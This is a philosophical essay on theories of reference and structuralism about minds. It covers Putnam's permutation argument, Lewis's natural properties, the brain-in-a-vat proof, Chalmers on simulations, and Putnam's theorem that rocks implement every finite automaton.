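Putnam himself helped invent causal theories of reference. He and Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that we can use a name without knowing any description that identifies its bearer. Someone names a thing, other people pick up the name intending to use it for the same thing, and a historical chain connects later speakers to the original naming. Putnam later stressed that this leaves much unexplained. To name something, we have to single it out, for example by pointing, and it is no easier to explain what a pointing finger refers to than what a word refers to.

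Later theorists tried to explain reference in more basic terms. Gareth Evans, for example, proposed that a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs we express with it. But the main source of most people's beliefs about electrons is probably a textbook, so Evans required a causal chain of the right type. A memory of Felix also has many causes besides Felix, including the light that reached the eye, and a causal theorist has to explain why the memory is of Felix and not the light.

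In the four-object example, though, a causal theory seems to give the right answer. Felix caused the memory and Rex didn't, so the memory is about Felix.

Putnam answered that adding a causal theory of reference to everything else we believe "is just adding more theory". The last line of the table shows what he meant. Suppose we add the sentence "a memory refers to whatever caused it". Under J, "caused" applies to Rex and the memory. The new sentence is therefore true under J, and so is "the memory refers to Felix", but "Felix" now refers to Rex. The causal theory is true on all 24 interpretations, so it doesn't help us choose one. It would help only if "caused" already referred to causation, but the theory was supposed to explain how words come to refer to anything.

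We can't avoid this problem by adding claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Putnam argues that words such as "would" also need an interpretation, and that each model includes one that makes the right claims true. This affects structural accounts such as Chalmers's, which rely on such claims. If we add these claims only as more sentences that must be true, we can permute what their words refer to, just as we can for the other sentences.

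Lewis replied, as Michael Devitt had before him, that Putnam had misunderstood what causal theorists propose. They require that words actually stand in the causal relation to their referents, not that an interpretation make the causal theory true. J fails this test because it assigns Rex to a name whose use goes back to Felix. It doesn't matter that J also reinterprets the word "caused", because Felix would have caused the memory even if nobody had ever had a word for causation.

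Putnam can ask what the word "causal" refers to in Lewis's reply. Lewis compares this to other arguments with sceptics, in which the rules let the wrong side win. If the realist answers by repeating the causal theory, this begs the question, and if the realist gives any other answer, the sceptic can ask what gives the words of that answer their reference. But a person can lose such an argument and still have given a correct explanation, one that also explains why its own words refer to what they do.

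Lewis also thought people find Putnam's charge convincing for a deeper reason. Putnam wrote, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If we give our words their reference by deciding how they are to refer, then any constraint on reference is something we have said or thought, and so really is more theory. Lewis concluded that reference can't depend on our decisions alone, and that our thoughts determine neither what they refer to nor how this is settled.

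Lewis seems to be right to distinguish satisfying a constraint from having a true theory of it. He also noticed that Putnam can't consistently do without this distinction. Putnam allowed that a special mental power of grasping things would fix what our thoughts refer to, if we had one. But we could add "the mind grasps cats" to our theory and permute what its terms refer to as well. If grasping would fix reference without our having to interpret the word "grasp", then causation should be able to do so too.

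Most functionalists can give the causal reply, since they already accept causation as a real relation between minds and their surroundings. The reply is harder to give for someone who thinks that only the pattern of relations matters. The permutation that turned I into J also turned causation into another relation, which has the same pattern but holds between Rex and the memory. If only pattern distinguishes relations, there is no reason for causation to fix reference rather than this other relation.

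The ontic structural realist could answer that causation is one of the relations that make up the world, while its rival is only a list of pairs that we invented. We saw the same defence against Newman, though here it may be enough that causation is special, whether or not anyone can explain why. But the structural realist must then use "structure" to mean the particular relations in the world, not only a pattern that other relations might share.

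### Natural properties as better referents

Lewis defended the causal theorists, but he thought that descriptions, rather than causes, often explain reference. If a detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, the name refers to whoever did them, or to whoever comes closest. This works because the detective's other words already refer. Putnam's paradox arises when we try to introduce all our words together, as referring to whatever makes our total theory true. Lewis called this global descriptivism, and he took the paradox to refute it, because there are far too many ways to choose what the words refer to so that the theory comes out true.

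Lewis therefore looked for a further constraint in the things we refer to. Most classes of things are arbitrary, such as the class containing a particular shoe, a sparrow and a drop of ink. Only a few reflect real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis proposed that these natural classes are more eligible to be what our words mean, and that the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making our theory true with giving our words eligible referents. Since the world may not contain eligible referents that make a given theory true, the theory can be false after all.

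Lewis thought that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. But we had words for cats and sticks long before we had words for mass or charge. He explained this by saying that naturalness comes in degrees, and that a property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach it from the fundamental ones. The chain for "cat" is long, but shorter than the one for "cherry in worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, otherwise…"

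Putnam's example at the end of *Models and Reality*, where "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" refers to cats, is harder for Lewis because dogs are just as natural a class as cats. But a permutation also changes what all the other predicates apply to. If we pair each cat with a particular dog, "purrs" will apply to the dogs whose partners purr, and "weighs more than" will hold between animals because of what their partners weigh. These classes and relations are unnatural, so the interpretation does badly by Lewis's standard, which is the overall eligibility of the referents.

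Lewis didn't expect naturalness to settle every question about reference. Quine had asked how we know that a word refers to rabbits and not to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in rabbits' lives. Lewis thought these alternatives were at most a little less eligible than rabbits. He accepted some indeterminacy of this moderate kind, in which the rival interpretations have much in common.

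Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and thought it conflicted with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that a physicalist ought to believe them. He also rejected Putnam's treatment of naturalness as more theory. The referents have to be natural, and it isn't enough to interpret the word "natural" so that our theory of naturalness comes out true. Van Fraassen, in another article titled *Putnam's Paradox*, calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism" because it treats the division between natural and arbitrary classes as real, and Lewis's solution depends on that division.

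Naturalness also can't rule out a permutation that leaves every natural property and relation as it was. Imagine a world with two halves that are exactly alike, each containing a woman who remembers her cat Felix. Let p exchange each thing with its duplicate in the other half. "Cat" still applies to the same two animals, and "weighs more than" holds between the same pairs. But the first woman's name "Felix" now refers to the other woman's cat, and her word "I" refers to the other woman. Everything she says keeps its truth value, and no word has become less natural. To rule out this interpretation, we need the fact that her own cat caused her memory. Naturalness may in turn settle cases that causes leave open, since a cat and the cat's undetached parts have much the same effects on us.

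Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis really held the theory he presented in *Putnam's Paradox*, a theory that *Lewis on magnetism* calls "Magnetised Global Descriptivism". Lewis wrote in *Putnam's Paradox* that he was following Putnam in starting with language, but would have preferred to start with what people believe and want and derive the meanings of their words from that. But he thought this would only move the problem. We would then have to ask what makes a belief about cats rather than something else, which is the original question for a structural account of the observer.

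### Are models the wrong tool?

Sher thinks Putnam went wrong before anyone proposed a constraint, by using the theory of models to find out what ordinary words refer to. The logician Alfred Tarski devised the modern version of that theory in 1936 to explain when one sentence follows logically from others. "Felix is a cat, so there is a cat" is valid whatever "cat" means. To test such an inference, we keep the meanings of logical words such as "there is" fixed and let "cat" refer to anything. Models are therefore designed to leave out what ordinary words actually refer to.

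Abbott and Hauser make a similar point about linguistics. Linguists use models to work out how the truth of a sentence depends on what its words refer to. They take the reference of the words as given and don't claim to explain where it came from.

The permutation proof uses hardly any model theory, so Sher answers it separately. She accepts that neither a set of uninterpreted sentences nor a list of which sentences are true can determine reference. But a theory of reference is one that people already understand. When we say that causes fix reference, we take the word "cause" from other parts of our knowledge, where we have already learned to use it. Later we can examine how it got its reference there, relying for the moment on other words, so we never have to interpret all our words at once.

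This is a good description of how people investigate reference, but it doesn't help a purely structural mind. Sher says that some words must come with their meaning already fixed, because "we cannot get something from nothing". She thinks nobody could start with nothing fixed, but a structural mind would have to, because all its states need an interpretation and it has none to begin with. If Sher is right, Putnam hasn't shown that we can't explain reference, but he has shown that relations among thoughts are not enough to produce it.

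Norton-Smith draws the stronger conclusion that understanding must involve more than following rules. He relies on John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese and answers Chinese questions by matching symbols according to English instructions. The man's answers are correct, but he doesn't understand them. A realist who agrees can deny Putnam's assumption that understanding a language is only knowing how to use it. Someone who thinks that minds are structures can't easily do the same, since whatever else understanding requires might well not be structural.

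### Putnam's own answer, and why he gave it up

Putnam didn't believe that "cat" might refer to cherries. He thought the moderate realist was mistaken to describe the whole use of a language and then ask for its interpretation as something extra. In his view, to understand a sentence is to know how one would verify it, so someone who knows this for every sentence already understands the language and needs no separate interpretation. We can reject the model in which "cat" refers to dogs because we don't use "cat" for dogs. Putnam thought a realist can't say this, because the realist would also have to explain what "dogs" refers to in that sentence.

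He called this position internal realism. It may seem attractive for a structural account of minds, since it seems a structure could contain procedures for verifying sentences. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)* (2017), Putnam himself thought in the early 1980s that functionalism, which he took to concern only what goes on inside a mind, supported a verificationist theory of meaning and perhaps even required one.

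But internal realists have to give up the idea that the world might differ from the best theory we could have of it. This is a large concession for someone asking whether a structural mind can know an independent world. Lewis also doubted that Putnam had given any reason to make it. Even if the permutation argument succeeded, the world would still have many parts, and those parts would belong to many classes. The argument would show only that our words have too many interpretations, which is no reason to think that the world depends on our theories.

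Putnam began to reconsider within a decade and eventually abandoned internal realism. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that verificationism is incoherent and amounts to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. By 2007 he was willing to call himself a metaphysical realist again, though he still denied that the world has a single correct description. He held that once we have chosen a way of describing the world, our description is objectively true or false. He returned to the problem of reference through work on perception and concluded that functionalism would have to change as well.

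## What could a brain in a vat know?

Suppose a scientist keeps a living brain in a vat and connects it to a computer, which simulates a world and a body within it. When the simulated body's eyes or skin would receive a signal, the computer sends a matching signal to the brain, and when the brain commands a leg to move, the simulated leg moves. The brain goes through the same internal states as a brain in a head, and things seem to it just as they seem to anyone else. According to Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, philosophers usually suppose that this story only updates an older one, in which René Descartes imagined that a demon produced all his conscious experience.

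Take the woman who remembers a table in the corner of her kitchen, and a brain in a vat with exactly the same inner structure as hers. The brain seems to remember a table too, but it has never been in a kitchen. A sceptic concludes that the woman doesn't know about her own table either:

1. If she knows that there is a table in her kitchen, she knows that she is not a brain in a vat.
2. She does not know that she is not a brain in a vat.
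3. So she does not know that there is a table in her kitchen.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* presents the argument in this form, and a sceptic can repeat it for almost any belief about the external world. It doesn't require that anyone is likely to be in a vat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat*, the reason for thinking that she can't know she isn't in one is that her experience would be the same if she were. The other premise rests on a principle that Helton (2023) spells out in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*: if you know one thing, and know that it entails another, then you know the other too.

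Putnam tried to prove that we are not brains in vats. Chalmers accepts that we can't know this, but denies that our ordinary knowledge depends on it.

### Putnam's proof

Putnam gave his proof in the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History*, which also contains the permutation argument. He relied on only a modest part of the causal theory of reference, the claim that a word can't refer to things its users have had no suitable contact with. He illustrated this with an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and its line is not a picture of him, however good the likeness.

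Putnam also chose a special version of the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes. The only objects in the universe are brains, a vat and a laboratory full of computers. All this came about by chance, and the brains have always been in the vat. So there are no engineers who have seen real trees and vats and could pass on words for them. Putnam's argument then has six steps:

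1. A word refers to things of a certain kind only if people's use of it has the right causal connection to things of that kind.
2. A lifelong brain in a vat uses the word "vat" because of signals from the computer. The real vat keeps the brain alive, but has no special connection to its use of this word.
3. So the brain's word "vat" does not refer to vats. If it refers to anything, it refers to simulated vats, or to whatever in the computer produces the experience of seeing one.
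4. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is not true. In the simulation it has a whole body and is not in a vat.
5. The thought is also false when someone who has never been in a vat thinks it.
6. So "I am a brain in a vat" is false in either case, and therefore I am not a brain in a vat.

Anthony Brueckner objected in 1986 that this argument shows only that a sentence is false, which doesn't settle whether we are brains in vats. Perhaps the woman can establish that "I am a brain in a vat" is false in her language, whether or not that language is English. To conclude that she isn't in a vat, she also has to know that the sentence means that she is in one. It does mean this in English. But if she is in a vat, she speaks a language that only sounds like English, in which the sentence is about simulated vats. So it seems she has to know that she isn't in a vat before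 she can know what she has proved.

Defenders of Putnam reply that people don't need to investigate the world to know that their own word "vat" refers to vats. Anyone can say this about their own language and be right. If the woman's word refers to vats, and the word used by a brain that has always been in a vat doesn't, then she isn't such a brain. Ludwig's *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992) likewise rejects the widespread claim that we couldn't know what our own words mean if a causal theory of reference were true.

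The reply seems correct, but it doesn't help the woman find out whether she is a brain in a vat, which is what she wanted to know. A brain in a vat could go through the same reasoning word for word, and each sentence would be true in the brain's own language. It would correctly conclude that it is not a brain in a simulated vat.

Putnam's proof also doesn't apply to people who entered the vat recently. If a surgeon removed the woman's brain last night, she had already learned the word "vat" from real vats. When she wonders this morning whether she is a brain in a vat, she is wondering about real vats, and the answer is yes. Helton lists eight philosophers who have raised this objection, including Wright and Brueckner.

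Finally, the proof depends on the words in which we state the hypothesis. Chalmers raises this objection in a note to *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003). Putnam had argued elsewhere that people on a planet exactly like ours, except that another liquid fills its lakes, would refer to that liquid by the word "water". This is an instance of content externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. But according to Chalmers, the reference of words such as "friend", "philosopher" and "action" doesn't depend on the speaker's surroundings in this way. He therefore defines "envatted" to mean having a mind that receives its inputs from a computer simulation of a world and sends its outputs there. A lifelong brain in a vat could then think "I am envatted" and be right.

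A visitor to the laboratory could see what the brain was missing, even if the brain had no word for its situation. Its inability to express the worry that it might be in a vat would be one more thing wrong with its position.

There may be other ways to know that one isn't in a vat. Christopher Peacocke argues that seeing a cube is evidence that there is a cube, and that philosophical reflection shows there are no cubes in a simulation. Someone who sees a cube can therefore know that they aren't in a simulation. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), replies with an example. A reliable authority tells you that half of all people, chosen at random, have just received a drug that makes them hallucinate normal-looking surroundings. Even if you then really see a cat, you should be only 50 per cent confident that it is there. Similarly, if we learned that half of those with experiences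 like ours were in simulations, seeing a cube wouldn't entitle us to be sure that we weren't. This reply works only if we have some reason to think that simulations are common, and Chalmers acknowledges how much his case relies on that.

### Are the brain's beliefs false?

The sceptic's other premise assumes that a brain in a vat is wrong about tables, which Putnam doubted. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018), Chalmers singles out a paragraph in which Putnam suggested that the brain's word "tree" might refer to simulated trees, or to the electronic impulses that cause its experiences of trees. If so, the brain would be right when it thinks "There is a tree in front of me".

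Chalmers agrees with the conclusion but thinks a causal theory of reference gives little reason to accept it. A word can have a cause without referring to anything. The loss of oxygen may have led chemists to talk of "phlogiston", but the word referred to nothing, and the same might be true of the brain's word "tree". Some words also can't be reinterpreted. "Three" and "philosopher" mean the same inside and outside the vat, so if the brain thinks it is talking to three philosophers, we can't make its belief true by giving either word another meaning.

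His argument of 2003 did not start from a theory of reference. He argued that the hypothesis that one has always been in a simulation is equivalent to a combination of three older ideas, together with the claim that someone designed the computations to simulate a world:

- Physical processes consist of computations at a deeper level.
- Our minds lie outside physical space and time, but exchange signals with things inside it.
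- Beings outside physical space and time created it.

Some physicists have taken the idea about computation seriously, Descartes believed something like the idea about minds, and many religious people believe in a creator. All three ideas could be false, but none implies that there are no tables. If we discovered that atoms were made of bits, we would conclude that tables were too. So the hypothesis that we are in a simulation is a claim about what tables are made of, and someone who accepted it could still believe in tables.

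Chalmers argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could also be what real physics consists of. This is his answer to the objection that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. If he is right, it doesn't matter what hardware carries out the computation or whether somebody built it as a simulation. But the computation must cause our experiences in the right way, so a simulation with nobody connected to it would be only a simulation.

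### One belief in detail

In the 2018 paper, Chalmers based his answer explicitly on structure:

1. Every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a claim about structure.
2. If a positive structural claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.
3. So if a positive physical claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.

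A positive claim is about what exists, not about what doesn't. The argument needs this restriction because a simulation contains extra things, such as the computer. The equivalence in the first premise comes from Ramsey sentences. "Mass", for example, means whatever property plays the mass role, and we can describe that role without using the word "mass".

His example is the belief that there is an object with a mass of two kilograms three metres from me. Mass in kilograms is a function φ that assigns a number to each object, and distance in metres is a function ψ that assigns a number to each pair of objects. Let R₁(φ) mean that φ plays the mass role, so that objects with a higher φ are, roughly, harder to accelerate, more strongly subject to gravity and heavier to the touch. Let R₂(ψ) mean that ψ plays the distance role. Distance changes continuously as things move, things usually affect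 each other more when they are close, and things at a certain distance normally look that far away. The belief then becomes:

∃x ∃φ ∃ψ (R₁(φ) & R₂(ψ) & φ(x) = 2 & ψ(x, me) = 3)

Suppose the believer is a lifelong brain in a vat that seems to see a bag of flour. A set of data in the computer causes this experience. The data include the number 2 and the coordinates (1, 2, 2), and the program has placed the brain's simulated body at (0, 0, 0). If the simulated body pushes the bag with a force of 10 newtons, the program divides by 2 and makes the bag accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. If the body lifts the bag, the program uses the same number to calculate how heavy it feels. Having that number in that place therefore plays the mass role. The program calculates the distance as √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 and uses it to determine how large the bag looks and whether an outstretched hand can reach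 it. So there is an x with φ(x) = 2 and ψ(x, me) = 3, and the belief is true.

If someone in the laboratory weighed these data, the scale would not read two kilograms. Chalmers raises the same difficulty for the Empire State Building, which has a mass of 331 million kilograms. Engineers might simulate it perfectly on circuits weighing a few grams, and nothing in those circuits would have a mass of 331 million kilograms. His solution is that "mass" refers to whatever property plays the mass role in the speaker's own surroundings. If we aren't in a simulation, that property isn't computational, and nothing in our computers has enough of it. If we are in a simulation, mass has always been a computational property, and the building does have a mass of 331 million kilograms.

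This introduces some content externalism, because the brain and the visitor to the laboratory refer to different properties by "mass". Critics of Putnam complain that such answers change the subject, because people want to know whether they are on a train, not whether they are on something that a brain in a vat would call a "train". Helton thinks a structuralist could avoid the complaint by holding that the English word "train" already applies to anything that moves on tracks and carries people or goods, including things in a computer. But Chalmers's own view combines the two approaches, and Helton notes that Chalmers doesn't claim to escape it entirely.

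Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the brain's beliefs are true. Chalmers did not argue that they are knowledge, though he was inclined to think they are if we have knowledge in an ordinary world. If a brain has always been in a vat, its memory of a simulated table seems to meet the usual conditions for knowledge, since it is about that table and is correct because the table caused it.

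### How much of the answer is structure?

Chalmers accepts Newman's objection, so he doesn't try to state our beliefs in logical and mathematical terms alone. He also keeps other words, including "cause", "law", "natural", "part", "object" and "me", as well as words for conscious experiences.

The answer to scepticism depends on what the world must be like for our beliefs to be true. If our beliefs required only a pattern, they would be true in almost any world and would contain almost no information about ours. If they required tables to have a particular intrinsic nature, they might be false in a simulation. Chalmers thinks they require only the right causes and the right experiences, and that we know so much because they require so little.

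A simulation also differs from an ordinary world in its causal structure. The properties of simulated objects are less fundamental, the laws connecting them can be broken, and a central processor stands between each cause and its effect. Chalmers replies that we might discover the same about our own world. Physicists might find that mass comes from something deeper, or that the law of gravitation holds only in our region of the cosmos. Theologians might turn out to be right that God brings about every effect. None of these discoveries would make us conclude that nothing had ever had a mass, so our beliefs about mass can't have ruled them out. This seems right for everyday beliefs, though a physicist who believes that mass is fundamental would be wrong in a simulation.

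Words for experience are harder to fit into a structural account of the observer. Chalmers describes himself as a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness. Stoljar argues in *Chalmers v Chalmers* that this combination is inconsistent. In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers denies that there is even an apparent conflict between the two views as people usually understand them. Whoever is right, someone who thinks an observer is only a structure has to describe experiences by their roles too. "The property that causes experiences of heaviness" would become "the property that causes inner states with such-and-such a role".

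A functionalist could probably accept this, because the computer causes the brain's inner states. But Chalmers's argument works only if the brain's beliefs are about the computer, and Putnam showed with his permutations that a pattern of relations alone can't determine what beliefs are about.

### Is there more to space than its role?

Many people will still feel that the simulated bag of flour isn't three metres from anything. Its data might be on the same chip as the data for the simulated body, or spread over several. Jonathan Vogel argues that real distance is more fundamental than its counterpart in a computer and, unlike that counterpart, obeys necessary truths. If one thing is a metre from a second, which is a metre from a third, the first can't be five metres from the third. The numbers in a computer follow this rule only because somebody wrote the program that way.

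Chalmers's general reply, that we might discover the same about our own world, works well for fundamentality. Physicists have seriously considered that space might emerge from something that isn't spatial, and they don't conclude that nothing is three metres long. The reply is less convincing for necessity, because Vogel could insist that a quantity which merely happens to obey the rule isn't distance.

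Terry Horgan objects that we know space by more than its role. He thinks experience acquaints us directly with shape and distance, and that a brain in a vat attributes these properties to things that don't have them. Chalmers partly agrees. He calls the space we seem to experience "Edenic", after the Garden of Eden, and compares it to colour. An apple looks as if a simple quality of redness covered its surface. Science suggests that no such quality exists, yet we still say that apples are red, meaning that they have whatever property normally makes things look that way. Similarly, we experience space as Euclidean and independent of any point of view, but physicists have not described it that way since relativity. Ordinary claims about size, such as that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall, are still true. If nothing in our own world has the spatial properties we seem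 to experience, the brain in the vat is no worse off than we are.

Horgan accepts this account of colour but not of space. He thinks that the space around us is the space we experience, and nothing in a computer could count as space. Chalmers finds it unclear why not. Horgan may be right about how people thought of space before they learned any physics. But then he has to accept that if physicists are right that space is relative, many ordinary beliefs about distance could also be false outside the vat.

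Peacocke tests the idea of a space role with an imaginary world with two spatial dimensions. Sounds there affect each other only if they are close in pitch, and they can move from one pitch to another. Pitch therefore does much of what a third dimension would do, yet it doesn't seem to be a direction in space. Chalmers, in reply, asks us to imagine discovering that our own world is like this, and that differences in pitch have always caused our experiences of a third dimension. We would probably say that this dimension had turned out to consist of pitch. He is less sure what we should say if pitch affected how things move and interact but not our spatial experience.

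His hesitation matters for a purely structural observer. If something counts as space partly because it causes spatial experiences, we need to know what makes an experience spatial. Peacocke suspects that this is circular, because we naturally describe a spatial experience as an experience of space. Chalmers avoids the circle by defining spatial experiences in terms of Edenic space, which he thinks we grasp in a way that isn't structural. A purely structural observer couldn't grasp it that way. It would need either an account of space that didn't mention experience or one that defined spatial experience by its role. Chalmers is interested in the first kind of account, and sees Peacocke's example as a threat to it.

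Even if Vogel or Horgan is right, the structural beliefs of a brain in a vat would still be true, as Chalmers points out. The brain might be wrong that a bag of flour is three metres away, but it would be right that something causes its experience of the bag, responds to pushes in a regular way and will still be there tomorrow.

### Other people in the simulation

Suppose the brain believes that a friend feels joy. Helton imagines a simulation whose makers died out long ago. Nearly eight billion people seem to live in it, but each is a program that looks up a suitable response to every situation in what is effectively an enormous table. From the outside, nobody could tell these programs from people. They have no mental life, so the brain's belief is false.

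Helton argues that functionalism doesn't solve the problem for beliefs about feelings. On any plausible version of functionalism, the role of joy includes its effects on other mental states, and a program that only produces the right laughter has no state with those effects. A train is different, because anything that runs on tracks and carries passengers does all that a train needs to do, and anyone can see it doing so. The problem also affects beliefs about politics, religion and art, because much of what we know about them is about what people think.

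Chalmers never claimed that his argument covered other minds, and he agrees that structuralism does little to rule out a world in which nobody else is conscious. He doubts that anyone could build Helton's programs, because the number of situations to list would grow too fast. He also thinks that few conscious beings would be alone in this way. If a million simulations each contained one conscious person and a single simulation contained a billion, a thousand times as many people would live in company as alone.

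On the view that minds are structures, Helton's programs lack minds because they lack the inner structure of a mind. If the computer simulated each person's brain in full, those people would then have minds, and the belief about the friend could be true. The brain in the vat can't tell which of these simulations it is in, but none of us can directly observe another person's mind either.

The same condition applies to an observer who has no brain in a vat and exists only as part of the simulation. Chalmers thinks most of this observer's beliefs would also be true, as long as running the right computation is enough to have a mind. Others think it may not be enough. Summers and Arvan (2021) argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that if panpsychism is true (roughly, the view that the basic constituents of matter have some form of experience), a brain in a vat may be the only kind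 of observer that could live in a simulation.

### When the structure is missing

The argument so far has concerned a complete simulation that lasts a lifetime. Chalmers reached different verdicts on other cases, most of them in the 2003 essay:

| Situation | Beliefs about the present | Beliefs about the past |
|---|---|---|
| A lifelong simulation of a whole world | Mostly true | Mostly true |
| An ordinary life, then a simulation since yesterday | Often false about present surroundings | True up to yesterday |
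| A brain and a simulation both created yesterday, with memories in place | Mostly true | Often false |
| A lifelong simulation of one region | True nearby, false further away | True of events in the region |
| Experiences that nothing causes | False | False |

The brain could have the same inner structure in all five situations. Whether its beliefs are true depends on what it is connected to, and for how long. If a scientist put someone into a simulation yesterday and they now seem to be in a Las Vegas casino, they are thinking of the real Las Vegas and wrongly believe they are there. Someone who has lived in the simulation all their life could have the same experience and be right, because their name "Las Vegas" has only ever referred to the simulated city.

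The brain created yesterday is the hardest case for an account of memory. In 2003, Chalmers held that many of its beliefs about the past would be false, because the events it seems to remember never happened. By 2018 he was inclined to count more of these beliefs as true, because whoever created the memories would have needed a model of the events, and many of the beliefs might be true of that model. Suppose the makers modelled a kitchen in detail to give the brain a memory of a table. That memory has a cause with the right structure. But the brain also seems to remember having breakfast at the table for years, and if the makers only calculated how the kitchen would look, there were no breakfasts. How much of the brain's apparent past is real would depend on how much of it the makers had to model.

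Eric Schwitzgebel has raised a similar worry about small simulations, such as one containing a single city. Residents who "return" from a trip would arrive with false memories of places that don't exist. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that something has to produce those false memories. If he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and a crude model would soon have been noticeable. The people whom the residents remember would have memories of other people in turn, and before long the makers would be simulating most of the Earth. He accepts that a simulation of one person thinking about philosophy for a few minutes could be made without simulating so much else. But he argues that even if there were a million of these for every large simulation, about a thousand times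 as many people would live in the large ones, which would hold billions each. He still allows at least a one in ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is a small one.

This argument assumes that the makers can produce convincing memories only by modelling what the memories are about. They might instead alter the brain directly so that it never noticed a gap. Chalmers sets these cases aside because they raise doubts about our own reasoning and could arise without any simulation. That may be a fair way to divide the subject, but it leaves the observer with no defence against such cases.

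In the last row of the table, there is no structure outside the brain for its beliefs to match. Its experiences are random but, by an enormous coincidence, as orderly as ours. Chalmers concedes that its beliefs about the physical world are false, and argues on other grounds that we are not in its position. This hypothesis leaves the order in our experience unexplained, which makes it far worse than many others that do explain it, so we are entitled to reject it. The argument requires less of inference to the best explanation than replies to scepticism usually do, because it doesn't have to show that an ordinary world explains our experience better than a simulation would.

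But the random brain would reason in the same way and be wrong. Its inner structure is the same as ours, so it could not discover the mistake from that structure. Some physical theories predict such brains, called Boltzmann brains, which form by chance with apparent memories of events that never happened. We are entitled to the inference only if we assume that orderly experience usually has an orderly cause, and a structural account of the observer has to explain why that assumption is reasonable.

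## Does functionalism find the same mind in too many places?

Putnam argued in 1988 that if minds are computations, the same mental states also occur in rocks. Every rock would then contain an observer with baseless memories, without a brain or the freak accident that produces a Boltzmann brain.

The argument depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement, or carry out, a computation. A finite automaton is a simple abstract computer with a finite list of formal states and a rule that gives the next state for each. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes the simple mapping account, on which a physical system implements an automaton if some mapping f from physical states to formal states preserves the transitions. So if the system is in state p, and the rule takes f(p) to m, the system must go into a state q with f(q) = m. Several physical states can map to the same formal state,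 as when a computer's memory cell stores the same bit over a range of charges.

### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences can reach, implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) reconstructs the proof. The proof's main physical premise is that an open system never returns to exactly the same total state, because radiation from some natural clock is always changing it a little.

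Take an automaton with two states, A and B, which always goes from A to B and from B to A. Watch a rock for four minutes, and let s₁ cover all the total states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ those in the second, and so on. These four don't overlap, because no total state recurs. Now define two new physical states:

a = s₁ or s₃
b = s₂ or s₄

If we map a to A and b to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton requires. We could equally have chosen an automaton that cycles through three states, P, Q and R:

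| Minute | State of the rock | First automaton | Second automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | A | P |
| 2 | s₂ | B | Q |
| 3 | s₃ | A | R |
| 4 | s₄ | B | P |

Putnam's method works for any automaton and any length of time. He makes a computational state by listing physical states, much as Newman made a relation by listing pairs of objects. Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990, with less detail. He argued that the wall of his room runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation, so what a thing computes depends on the observer.

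Suppose that the woman's memory of her kitchen table is a computational state. She enters it after seeing the table, and it leads her to expect a table when she next goes into the kitchen. Some grouping of a rock's states follows the same sequence. If only the computation matters, the rock also remembers a kitchen table, even if it has never been near one. Her memory state would then occur in countless places where no table corresponds to it, so being in that state would be poor evidence of a table. Another grouping of the same rock's states gives a memory of a kitchen without a table, so it isn't clear what the rock remembers.

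A functionalist who defines a memory's role partly by its connections to real tables can reply that the rock has never interacted with one. Putnam's theorem doesn't rule out this reply, because it concerns automata without inputs. But Putnam also argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. What happens between input and output would then make no difference, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways.

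Hardly anyone concludes that rocks think. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) treats the result as a reason to reject the computational view of consciousness, since that view would also make clouds, rivers and the economy conscious. According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, defenders of computational theories generally accept that an unrestricted mapping would defeat their theories, so they try to restrict it.

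### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that the transitions must be reliable, and that Putnam matched only what the rock actually did. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock would have entered some other state, and Putnam's construction doesn't make that state part of b. Most automata also have states that a given run never reaches. If the rule takes one of these states, C, to D, Putnam's mapping can't reflect that transition because it assigns no physical state to C.

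Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the view that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers could accept this, since he says that a trace is all Putnam found, but he denies that a trace is enough for a mind. A videotape of someone's life goes through a matching sequence of states, but it could not have gone through a different sequence if the world had gone differently.

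A requirement about unrealised possibilities is quite natural for knowledge. The woman's memory is correct for a reason partly because she would not have remembered a table if there had been none. It may seem odd, though, that unrealised possibilities should affect what someone experiences now. Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking a connection in an inactive part of the system could change a person's experience, and Chalmers left that argument for separate treatment.

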